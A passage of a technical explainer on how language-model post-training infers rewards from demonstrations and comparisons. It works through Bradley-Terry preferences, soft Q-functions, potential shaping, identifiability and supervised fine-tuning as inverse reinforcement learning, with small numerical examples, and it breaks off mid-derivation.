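# Token-level and sequence-level rewards when a language model is fitted to demonstrations and comparisons together

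## What do demonstrations and comparisons tell us about a reward?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it on a huge body of documents, after which it continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A Llama 3.1 model with only this first training gives the right name, then continues with executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that was trained further, answers in two sentences and stops.

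That further training, called post-training, draws heavily on two kinds of data. A *demonstration* is a prompt and a response for the model to imitate. A *comparison* is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. People originally did all the writing and judging. Another language model often does it now, but the mathematics below is the same either way.

Demonstrations and comparisons don't contain scores, but they record what people chose to write and which of two responses they preferred. It is natural to suppose that a standard guided both choices. That standard can be treated as a reward, which is the quantity a program learns to maximize by trial and error in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that helpfulness or the quality of a summary is hard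 to capture in a reward formula, so developers have to infer the reward from behaviour. This leaves open whether the reward applies to the response as a whole or to each of the small steps that make it up.

### Text as a series of decisions

The steps are tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and on everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$,

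$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so many quantities in this subject can be split by token, whether or not the split is meaningful.

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for getting from one state to the next. In the *token-level decision process* for text generation, the state $s_t$ is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy, which gives each action a probability, is the language model itself. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the state is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is". The new state is "The color of the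 sky is", and the next action is "blue". The transitions are deterministic and known in advance, because each chosen token is added to the end of the text. A finished response and the path of states and actions that produced it can therefore each be recovered from the other.

The reward is the one part of the process that nobody hands over. Suppose that we had a token-level reward $r(s, a)$. Lambert notes that practice in this field usually does without discounting, the habit of counting later rewards for less, so the reward of a response is just the sum over its tokens:

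$$R(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t).$$

Deriving token-level rewards from a sequence-level reward $R$ is harder, because infinitely many token-level rewards are compatible with the same $R$. One of them gives $R$ to the last token and zero to every other token.

### Demonstrations as choices

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) puts demonstrations to use with no mention of reward. It adjusts the policy to raise

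$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The loss is the same as in the first round of training, except that implementations usually leave out the prompt tokens, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions. Researchers in control and robotics call the method behaviour cloning, and Sun and van der Schaar trace it to a self-driving system of 1988 that copied human drivers. Every token of the demonstration carries the same weight in this sum. Alternatives lose probability only because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. If the demonstrator made a slip, training raises the probability of the slip as well.

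Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same data with a different aim. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and looks for good behaviour; the inverse problem takes behaviour and looks for a reward that makes the behaviour likely. "Likely" presupposes some account of how the demonstrator chooses. It doesn't help to assume that demonstrators always choose an optimal response, because a reward of zero for everything makes every response optimal and so fits any data at all. A softer assumption works better. In Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, it has this form:

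$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, which gives the probability of each response before reward is taken into account. The exponential shifts probability towards high-reward responses, and a smaller $\beta$ strengthens this effect. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes the response about 22,000 times as likely.

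The formula isn't arbitrary. Take an agent that wants reward but pays a penalty for straying from the reference model, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) as the measure of straying. For any distribution $q$ over responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

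The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $q = p$. So $p$ is the best policy for such an agent. Lambert gives the same argument at greater length, since standard post-training uses this objective for the language model.

Applying it to a human demonstrator is a bolder step. People who write model answers do not sample from a language model and then correct for quality. What the assumption buys is tolerance of error, since a mediocre response keeps some probability, and a usable likelihood. The log-probability of one demonstration is

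$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

Fitting a reward to a demonstration means raising the reward of the demonstrated response relative to every other response the demonstrator could have written, because $Z(x)$ sums over all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ sequences of length 100. Nobody computes that sum directly, and much of the technical work on learning rewards from demonstrations is about how to avoid computing it.

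### Comparisons as choices between two

For comparisons the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s. Write $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one. Then

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that probability to 0.73, and a lead of two raises it to 0.88. Fitting a reward means maximising the average log probability of the observed preferences. In the usual implementation, which Lambert describes, a language model reads the prompt and response, and a small extra layer turns its internal state at the last token into one number. Lambert stresses that only differences in reward matter. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to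 a prompt changes no predicted comparison, so comparisons leave the absolute level of the reward undetermined.

The Bradley-Terry formula looks unrelated to the model of the demonstrator, but Li and colleagues derive both from one rule of choice. A demonstrator chooses among all possible responses. An annotator faces the same kind of choice with the menu cut down to two, so that $Z(x)$ cancels and what is left is

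$$\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \mid x) + p(y_l \mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

If the two responses are equally likely under the reference, the last term vanishes and this is the Bradley-Terry model, with reward measured in units of $\beta$. In practice they are not equally likely, but the standard formula omits the term anyway. Omitting it assumes that annotators, unlike demonstrators, give no weight to how ordinary a response looks, which seems reasonable for people asked which answer is better. But it also means that the models of demonstrations and comparisons have a little less in common than the derivation suggests.

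One can also write the comparison at the level of tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, replace each $R$ by the sum of token rewards along the response:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t} r(s_t^w, a_t^w) - \sum_{t} r(s_t^l, a_t^l)\right).$$

The probability is the same as before, but the formula now has several hundred unknowns, and the annotator gave one bit of information about two whole responses.

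### Three stages, or one objective

Developers have mostly used demonstrations and comparisons one after the other. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT starts with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, by Lambert's count. It then trains a reward model on comparisons for some 33,000 prompts, and finally uses reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to adjust the policy to score well on that reward model, with the penalty for straying from the SFT model. The later Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for SFT and about a million comparisons, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In Lambert's survey of 2026 recipes, laboratories train several specialist models and merge them into one. Later recipes still usually begin with SFT.

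Li and colleagues object that training in stages wastes information. Demonstrations shape the starting point and the reference model, but the reward model never sees them. If comparisons are scarce, the reward model will be poor, and the last stage will optimise a poor target. Demonstrations alone contain no examples of what to avoid, which hurts most where the line between acceptable and unacceptable has to be exact. Li and colleagues also cite work from 2018, on agents other than language models, in which demonstrations and comparisons together typically did much better than either alone. Lambert remarks that reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning pose the same high-level problem but usually count as separate fields.

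The joint alternative puts both kinds of data into one objective. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

$$J = w\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the weight $w$ (no relation to the subscript) says how much the demonstrations count. Li and colleagues treat it as a reflection of how much data there is of each kind. As written, the first term contains a policy and the second a reward, and nothing forces the two to have anything to do with each other. The rule of choice supplies the link: require $\pi$ to be the best policy for $R$ under the penalty, and a change in the reward changes the policy too. A demonstration then bears on the reward, and a comparison bears on the policy. Set $w$ to zero and the problem falls apart into the familiar stages of reward modelling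 and reinforcement learning.

### One wrong number

An annotator compares two 300-token accounts of the first Moon landing, identical and correct except that one gives the year as 1959 instead of 1969, and prefers the one with the right year. If the fitted rewards differ by two points, a sequence-level reward gives the whole inaccurate response a score two points lower. A token-level reward could assign the entire difference to the year's token.

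The reward could also differ on later tokens, because every token after the year follows a different text in the two versions. Taking 0.01 off each of 200 later tokens gives the same total as taking two points off the wrong year, and so does taking two points off the final full stop. All of these yield a predicted preference of 0.88, so the comparison alone cannot distinguish them. A demonstration of the correct account, by contrast, raises the probability of "1969" exactly where the year belongs. But it gives that token the same weight as every "the" and "of", so it doesn't indicate that the year mattered more than the other tokens.

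*Credit assignment* means deciding which tokens of a response were responsible for its good or bad outcome. The usual pipeline leaves this to the last stage, reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues call this an interesting contradiction, because the reward model learns to score complete responses and the training code applies that score at the final token, but the reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises token by token. The algorithm needs many sampled responses to identify the year as the cause of the bad outcome. Until it does, an update that lowers the probability of the bad response also lowers the probability of much of the sound text in it.

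Developers can get finer information by collecting more detailed labels. Process reward models, in Lambert's account, learn from labels on each step of a chain of reasoning, which a person or an automated system has to supply. Outcome reward models score every token, but in training every token of a response gets the same label, taken from the final answer. A token-level reading of demonstrations and comparisons is appealing because it might recover some of the finer detail from data that developers already have.

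Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards implied by the trained model dropped at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere, although the model was trained only on rankings of whole summaries. They made this example by hand, give a few more like it in an appendix, and call the evidence qualitative. It shows that judgements of whole responses can produce useful token-level credit, but not how often they do.

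The level of the reward affects how precisely training can correct a model, and it matters just as much to anyone inspecting what the model has learned. A low score on the Moon-landing answer is equally consistent with a reward that tracks factual accuracy and one that tracks something simpler, such as length, a bias that Lambert reports as a common complication of training on human preferences. Token rewards offer a way to see how each part of the answer contributes to the score. But many different sets of token rewards add up to the same total, so a set that puts the penalty on the incorrect year is only as trustworthy as the reasons for preferring it to the others.

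## How can one language model express both kinds of reward?

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a response, and thereby to the whole response. If training has made the model optimal for some reward, the probability of the response carries information about its total reward, and the token probabilities divide that information among the tokens. Comparing two derivations of the optimal policy shows exactly how. One treats the response as a single choice and the other treats it as a series of choices, but both give the same policy.

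### One choice among all responses

The best policy under the usual penalty for straying from the reference model has already appeared, as a model of the human demonstrator:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here it describes the trained policy. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that this form follows from the objective itself, whatever algorithm does the training. Solved for the reward, it reads

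$$R(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the *log-ratio reward* of the response, so called because a difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Anyone who has both models can compute it. The second term is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but it has the same value for every response to a given prompt. A policy therefore reveals the reward for which it is optimal, up to one unknown constant per prompt, and comparisons never depended on that constant anyway. Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits this by putting the log-ratio reward straight into the Bradley-Terry model. (Readers who check the formula in *From r to Q* will find no $1/\beta$ in the exponent there, which is correct only for $\beta = 1$.)

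### A chain of choices

The model now chooses one token at a time. In state $s$ it picks token $a$, receives reward $r(s,a)$, incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s))$, and moves to state $s'$, which is $s$ with $a$ added at the end. The *soft value* $V(s)$ is the highest achievable expected total of rewards minus penalties from $s$ onwards. It is zero after the last token because no rewards or penalties follow.

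The penalty has two parts. One of them, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, depends only on the token, so it can join the reward. The other, $-\beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$, depends on the policy we are looking for and has to stay outside for now. This gives the *soft Q-function*, the value of having chosen $a$ in $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(s').$$

This is a Bellman equation, the basic recursion of reinforcement learning. The value of a choice is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Many versions multiply $V(s')$ by a discount factor below one, but this one omits the factor, as is usual for language models.

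What remains in state $s$ is to pick the distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ that maximises $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[Q(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)]$. That is the earlier problem again with tokens in place of responses, and it has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

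$V$ is a softened maximum of the $Q$ values, in which the largest contributes most to the sum but every alternative contributes something. In principle, $V$ and $Q$ can be computed backwards, starting at the end of each response and working back to the prompt.

Taking the logarithm of the policy gives $\beta \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting the Bellman equation for $Q$ then gives the identity on which most of this subject rests:

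$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The log-ratio reward of a token is the token's own reward plus the change it makes in the value of the possible continuations. A token with no reward of its own can still score well if it leads to better continuations.

Add this up over a response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and the last survive, and the last is zero:

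$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

The single-choice derivation gave $R(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$ for the same sum. So the soft value of the prompt is $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the intractable sum over all responses.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive the same equivalence from the chain rule of probability. An energy-based model scores every complete sequence, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities, as in the single-choice solution. An autoregressive model, such as a language model, multiplies next-token probabilities to get the probability of a sequence. Dividing the total probability of all responses that share a beginning by the total for the beginning one token shorter gives a next-token probability.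 They show that the Bellman equation above, with $\beta = 1$ and the reference folded into the reward, follows from this calculation. The equivalence therefore doesn't depend on any reinforcement learning algorithm, even though the terms "value" and "reward" come from that field.

### Four responses, worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The reference model is uniform, so each response has probability 1/4 under it, and $\beta = 1$. If $\exp(R)$ is 6 for AA, 2 for AB, 1 for BA and 1 for BB, then the rewards are 1.792, 0.693, 0 and 0, and $Z = (6+2+1+1)/4 = 2.5$. The optimal policy gives the four responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

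Those four numbers determine every token probability. The first token is A with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the second is then also A with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The reference gives each of these tokens probability 0.5. For AA, the log-ratios are therefore $\ln 1.6 = 0.470$ for the first token and $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$ for the second. Their sum is 0.875, or $\ln 6 - \ln 2.5$, which is the total reward minus the value of the prompt.

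The calculation used no token-level reward. Suppose that the whole reward arrives with the second token. The soft value is then $\ln 2.5 = 0.916$ at the prompt, $\ln((6+2)/2) = \ln 4 = 1.386$ after a first A, and $\ln 1 = 0$ after a first B. The first A receives no reward itself but raises the soft value from 0.916 to 1.386, so its credit is 0.470. The reward after a second A is $\ln 6$, and the soft value before it was $\ln 4$, so the second A's credit is 0.405. A first B lowers the soft value from 0.916 to 0, so its credit is −0.916. Any token after it gets zero credit, because BA and BB are equally good.

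Next, we can change the token-level reward by giving one point for a first A and taking one point off whatever follows it, so that every response keeps its total. We could also go further and use the log-ratios themselves as the reward.

| | All reward at the end | One point for a first A | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of first A | 0 | 1 | 0.470 |
| Reward of second A | 1.792 | 0.792 | 0.405 |
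| Total for AA | 1.792 | 1.792 | 0.875 |
| Soft value of the prompt | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0 |
| Soft value after a first A | 1.386 | 0.386 | 0 |
| Resulting log-ratios for AA | 0.470, 0.405 | 0.470, 0.405 | 0.470, 0.405 |

The bottom row never changes because when a reward moves from one token to another, the soft values move by the same amount in the opposite direction, leaving the policy unchanged.

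The same thing happens with the wrong year in the account of the Moon landing. The log-ratio reward assigns credit where the soft value changes, regardless of which token receives the underlying reward. Suppose that a token-level reward deducts two points for the error, all at the final full stop. If no continuation can make up for the error, the soft value is two points lower after "1959" than it would have been after "1969". The log-ratio of the wrong year is then two points below that of the right one, and the full stop has the same log-ratio in both versions. If later text could correct the error, the soft value would fall by less at the year, and the rest of the penalty would fall on later tokens.

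However, the credit each token gets depends on the reference model. If the four rewards stay the same but the reference model follows a first A with another A only 10% of the time, the value after a first A drops to $\ln(0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 2) = \ln 2.4$, and the two log-ratios for AA become 0.345 and 0.916. Most of the credit is now on the second token, because a first A is worth less when the reference model seldom follows it with a second. Two teams with the same reward but different reference models would therefore correctly find different token credits.

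### Which token rewards are interchangeable

Moving reward between tokens in this way is *potential shaping*. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace $r$ by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping the rewards in the table's first column with $\Phi = 1$ after a first A and $\Phi = 0$ everywhere else gives the middle column. Shaping them with $\Phi = V$ gives the last column. By the log-ratio identity, the log-ratio reward is always the original reward shaped by its soft value.

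Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove their main theorem, which concerns classes of token-level rewards that predict the same preferences under the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to rankings of several responses. Every such class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. Shaping by $V$ doesn't change the predicted preferences, because it lowers the total for every response to a prompt by the same amount, $V(x)$, and a comparison depends only on the difference between two totals. Log-ratio rewards can therefore express every preference that token-level rewards can. Each class contains only one log-ratio reward, which is the only member whose soft value is zero in every state.

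Rafailov and colleagues define two rewards as equivalent if some function $\Phi$ connects them, but they put no condition on $\Phi$ after the last token. In text, that would make all rewards equivalent. Only one path leads to each state, so setting $\Phi(s)$ to the accumulated difference between any two rewards on the way to $s$ satisfies the equation. Their theorem avoids this problem by requiring $V = 0$ at the end of the response. With the same condition on $\Phi$, two token-level rewards are equivalent exactly when their totals over complete responses differ only by a constant for each prompt, which means they rank the responses to a prompt in the same order and with the same gaps.

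Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result for tasks of finite length, without discounting and with a positive $\beta$: two rewards have the same optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping whose potential is zero at the end. They penalise low entropy rather than distance from a reference model, but adding $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward converts the first problem into the second.

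### The free constant in the logits

For each state, a language model outputs one number per token, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The optimal policy has the same form, with $Q(s,a)/\beta$ as the logits. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though they note that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

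They also prove that the correspondence between token-level rewards and optimal Q-functions is one-to-one. Given $Q$, the Bellman equation determines the reward as $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) - V(s')$. Conversely, two different rewards must give different Q-functions. Working backwards from the ends of the responses, at the first place where the rewards disagree, the future values are equal because all later rewards match, so the Q-functions must differ there. The proof requires a process that never returns to an earlier state, which holds for text generation because each token makes the text longer.

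This sounds as though one could read off *the* token-level reward from a model after all. The trouble lies one step further on. Add a constant $c(s)$ to all the logits in a state, and the softmax returns the same probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, $Q$ and $V$ rise by $c(s)$ in that state, and the Bellman equation now returns

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - c(s'),$$

which is potential shaping with $\Phi = -c$. In the example, adding 3 to both logits after a first A takes three points off the reward of that A and adds three to either token that follows. So reward and Q-function determine each other, but many Q-functions share one policy, and the free constants in the logits are the potential. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both compute their losses from probabilities alone. Neither loss pushes the constants towards any particular values, and a reward read from the raw logits would partly reflect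 accidents of initialisation and training.

Developers can use the constants, which are a spare degree of freedom, to define an energy for the text. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can Be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) describes a training method that does this. In experiments on two language tasks and one vision task, the method reduced incoherence and exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real text and continuing text the model generated itself. The method requires an additional training signal that demonstrations and comparisons alone don't supply.

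### How much of a reward can behaviour reveal?

Work on inverse reinforcement learning had reached a similar conclusion before it was applied to language models. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) ask what an observer can learn about an agent's reward from perfect knowledge of its policy. They show that for any function of the state chosen as the soft value, exactly one reward fits both that value and the observed policy. Their main theorem covers endless tasks with a discount below one, and its proof relies on that discount. A separate section extends the result to finite tasks, in which only the value at the end is given in advance.

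They support it by counting the numbers in a reward and in a policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, which leaves $n$ numbers free, one soft value per state. In the two-token example, the model makes a choice in three states (the prompt, after A, after B), so the reward has six numbers, the policy supplies three, and three are free.

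With sequence-level rewards, four responses have three independent differences in reward, and the policy also has three free numbers. The counts also match for $k$ tokens and responses of length $T$: the policy has $(k-1)(1 + k + \dots + k^{T-1}) = k^T - 1$ free numbers, and the $k^T$ responses have $k^T - 1$ independent differences. Comparisons of whole responses therefore provide exactly as many facts as it takes to determine the policy, and a finer reward has nothing left to determine.

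The penalty for straying makes this possible. Without it, the best policy in the example would always answer AA, and an observer would learn only that AA has the highest reward. Rewards of 6, 5, 5 and 5 would produce the same behaviour as 6, 2, 1 and 1. With the penalty, the probabilities of the other responses show how much worse they are.

Cao and colleagues find ways to determine the reward. If two agents share a reward but discount the future differently, or act in worlds that respond differently to their actions, then under fairly mild conditions their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Text generation has no second world of this kind, because a chosen token is always added to the end. Another way is to assume that the reward doesn't change over time, but this requires states that the agent can revisit. No state recurs in text generation, and they note that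 one can add a constant to all the rewards of such a state without affecting any decision.

Cao and colleagues want to recover the reward, as well as the policy that developers deploy, because a reward should predict behaviour in changed circumstances. The three columns of the table show that this can fail badly. Suppose we cut responses off after one token, keep the token-level rewards, and compute the best policy again. The first reward is zero for either opening, so A has a probability of 0.5. That probability is 0.73 under the second reward and 0.8 under the log-ratio reward. The three rewards were equivalent for complete responses, but they produce different policies here because the potential is no longer zero where the text now ends.

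### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, transitions are deterministic, no state recurs, there is no discount, and the value at the end is zero.

Text doesn't need a discount factor. Earlier work on general decision processes used one to guarantee that the Bellman equation had a unique solution. As Blondel and colleagues explain, text has a maximum length and never loops, so the solution has an explicit formula without discounting. With a factor $\gamma$ below one, the identity has $\gamma V(s')$ in place of $V(s')$, and the plain sum of log-ratios no longer telescopes, because each intermediate state leaves a remainder of $(1-\gamma)V(s)$. These remainders don't cancel when two responses are compared, since the responses pass through different states.

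Assuming deterministic transitions is a more serious restriction. Transitions are deterministic while the model writes every token, but not when a user replies or a search engine returns a page in the middle of the sequence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that each transition then adds a residual, the difference between the value of the state that followed and the value expected beforehand. The residuals average to zero but don't vanish on any single trajectory, so a comparison between two conversations would mix the quality of the model's choices with luck in the replies or pages it received. Rafailov and colleagues propose extending their approach to dialogue and to models that browse the web, but their theorem would need an additional argument there because its proof relies on deterministic transitions.

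### What remains for the level of the reward to change

With unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible model, the comparisons determine the sequence-level reward up to a constant per prompt. Given $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$, that reward determines the policy, which determines the log-ratio of every token. Writing a token-level reward into the Bradley-Terry formula leads to the same log-ratios. So if two training methods for the same preferences distribute credit differently, the cause must be finite data, parameters that many states share, or an assumption that doesn't hold.

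Blondel and colleagues tested a related equivalence on synthetic languages with tiny vocabularies and short sequences, which make exact computation feasible. They trained one network to score whole sequences and another to predict the next token, both on examples of text. The two reached the same minimum loss, as the theory predicts. Their loss curves also stayed close throughout training, which the theory does not predict. The conversion formula also turned the scores of one model into the logits of the other. These results are good evidence that the algebra is right but little evidence about large models, because the researchers chose languages small enough to remove the difficulties that matter at scale.

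Data is the easiest of the three causes to see. If annotators in the example compare only AA with AB, the fitted reward difference is $\ln 6 - \ln 2$, which fixes the second token's probability at 0.75 and its log-ratio at 0.405. Those comparisons don't constrain the first token, so its log-ratio will depend on the model's starting point and architecture.

The exact results treat $Q$ as a table with an independent entry for every state and token, but a neural network shares parameters across entries, which makes it harder to analyze. Blondel and colleagues show that if no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the divergence between the two distributions over responses of $T$ tokens is at most $2T\varepsilon$. For 300 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 6, which would allow the two models' probabilities for a typical response to differ by a factor of about 400. This is a worst case,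 but the bound grows with length, so small errors per token provide little assurance about long responses.

The two forms also require a network to compute different things. A sequence-level scorer can read the finished response in both directions before scoring it. A next-token model has to score each token and, through $V(s')$, summarise everything that might follow, using only what came before. Blondel and colleagues call this a dual task. The computation needed to convert a next-token model into sequence scores grows linearly with length, whereas the computation for the explicit conversion in the other direction grows exponentially. Blondel and colleagues leave a formal comparison of how hard the two functions are to learn for future work, so equal expressive power is not yet a reason to expect equal results from the same amount of data.

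If log-ratios contain the future value, then searching for a likely continuation under a DPO-trained policy amounts to searching for one with high reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on 256 prompts from the Reddit summarisation task using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. With five beams and GPT-4 as the judge, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than without search. With more beams, the summaries became very long and won less often. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which a search finds responses that the learned reward overrates. The identity doesn't rule this out, because it ties a policy to the reward for which it is optimal, and that reward can still be wrong.

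## How does a demonstration give credit to each token?

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, but it changes the policy, and every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio reward. The credit a demonstration gives each token therefore depends on how training changes the probabilities at that token's position.

### One contrast at every prefix

Take a state $s$ in a demonstration, write $y$ for the token that the demonstrator chose there, and write $z_a$ for the model's logit for token $a$. SFT raises

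$$\log \pi(y \mid s) = z_y - \log \sum_a \exp(z_a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid s)}{\partial z_a} = \mathbf{1}[a = y] - \pi(a \mid s).$$

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same gradient, which is the one-hot vector of the demonstrated token (1 for that token, 0 for all others) minus the model's current probabilities. Suppose that after "The first Moon landing took place in" a model gives "1969" a probability of 0.6, "July" 0.3 and "1959" 0.1, and the demonstration continues with "1969". The update pushes the logit of "1969" up by 0.4, that of "July" down by 0.3 and that of "1959" down by 0.1. "July" could also have led to a correct answer, but its logit is pushed down three times as hard as that of the wrong answer, "1959", because the model gave it three times the probability.

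A demonstration of 300 tokens supplies 300 contrasts, each between the demonstrated token and the rest of the vocabulary. In each state, the pushes on the logits add up to zero, so SFT does not determine the free constant in the logits.

Averaged over many demonstrations, the push on token $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to how often the demonstrators choose $a$ there minus $\pi(a \mid s)$, so it is zero when the two are equal. In the example with two tokens and four responses, if the demonstrations follow the optimal policy's proportions, SFT recovers that policy's token probabilities (0.8 for a first A, 0.75 for a second) and the same token credits. A single demonstration of AA pushes A up at the prompt and again after the first A, but it gives no contrast for the state after B, where the policy can change only through parameters that the states share.

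The push on the demonstrated token is $1 - \pi(y \mid s)$, so it is larger when the model gave the token a lower probability. A comma with a probability of 0.2 gets a push of 0.8, while a year that determines whether the answer is right gets a push of only 0.1 if its probability was 0.9. When the demonstrator's phrasing is unusual, filler can therefore get more credit than the tokens that make the answer right.

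### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT learns a dense reward, with one number for each token, because its objective is a special case of an established method for inferring rewards from behaviour.

The method is inverse soft Q-learning, which Garg and colleagues introduced in *IQ-Learn* (2021). Older methods guess a reward, run reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, adjust the guess and start again. The inner loop is unnecessary if one searches over Q-functions, since a Q-function gives both the best policy and the reward directly. The search looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does as well as possible compared with the best policy:

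$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + H(\pi) \Big\} - \psi(r).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. It replaces the penalty for differing from a reference model, and $\beta$ is 1. The function $\psi$ is a regulariser that penalises some rewards more than others.

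Now set $\psi$ to zero. The inner maximum is by definition the soft value of the prompt, $V(x)$, averaged over prompts. The Bellman equation gives the reward as $r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$. Substituting both leaves

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(x)\Big].$$

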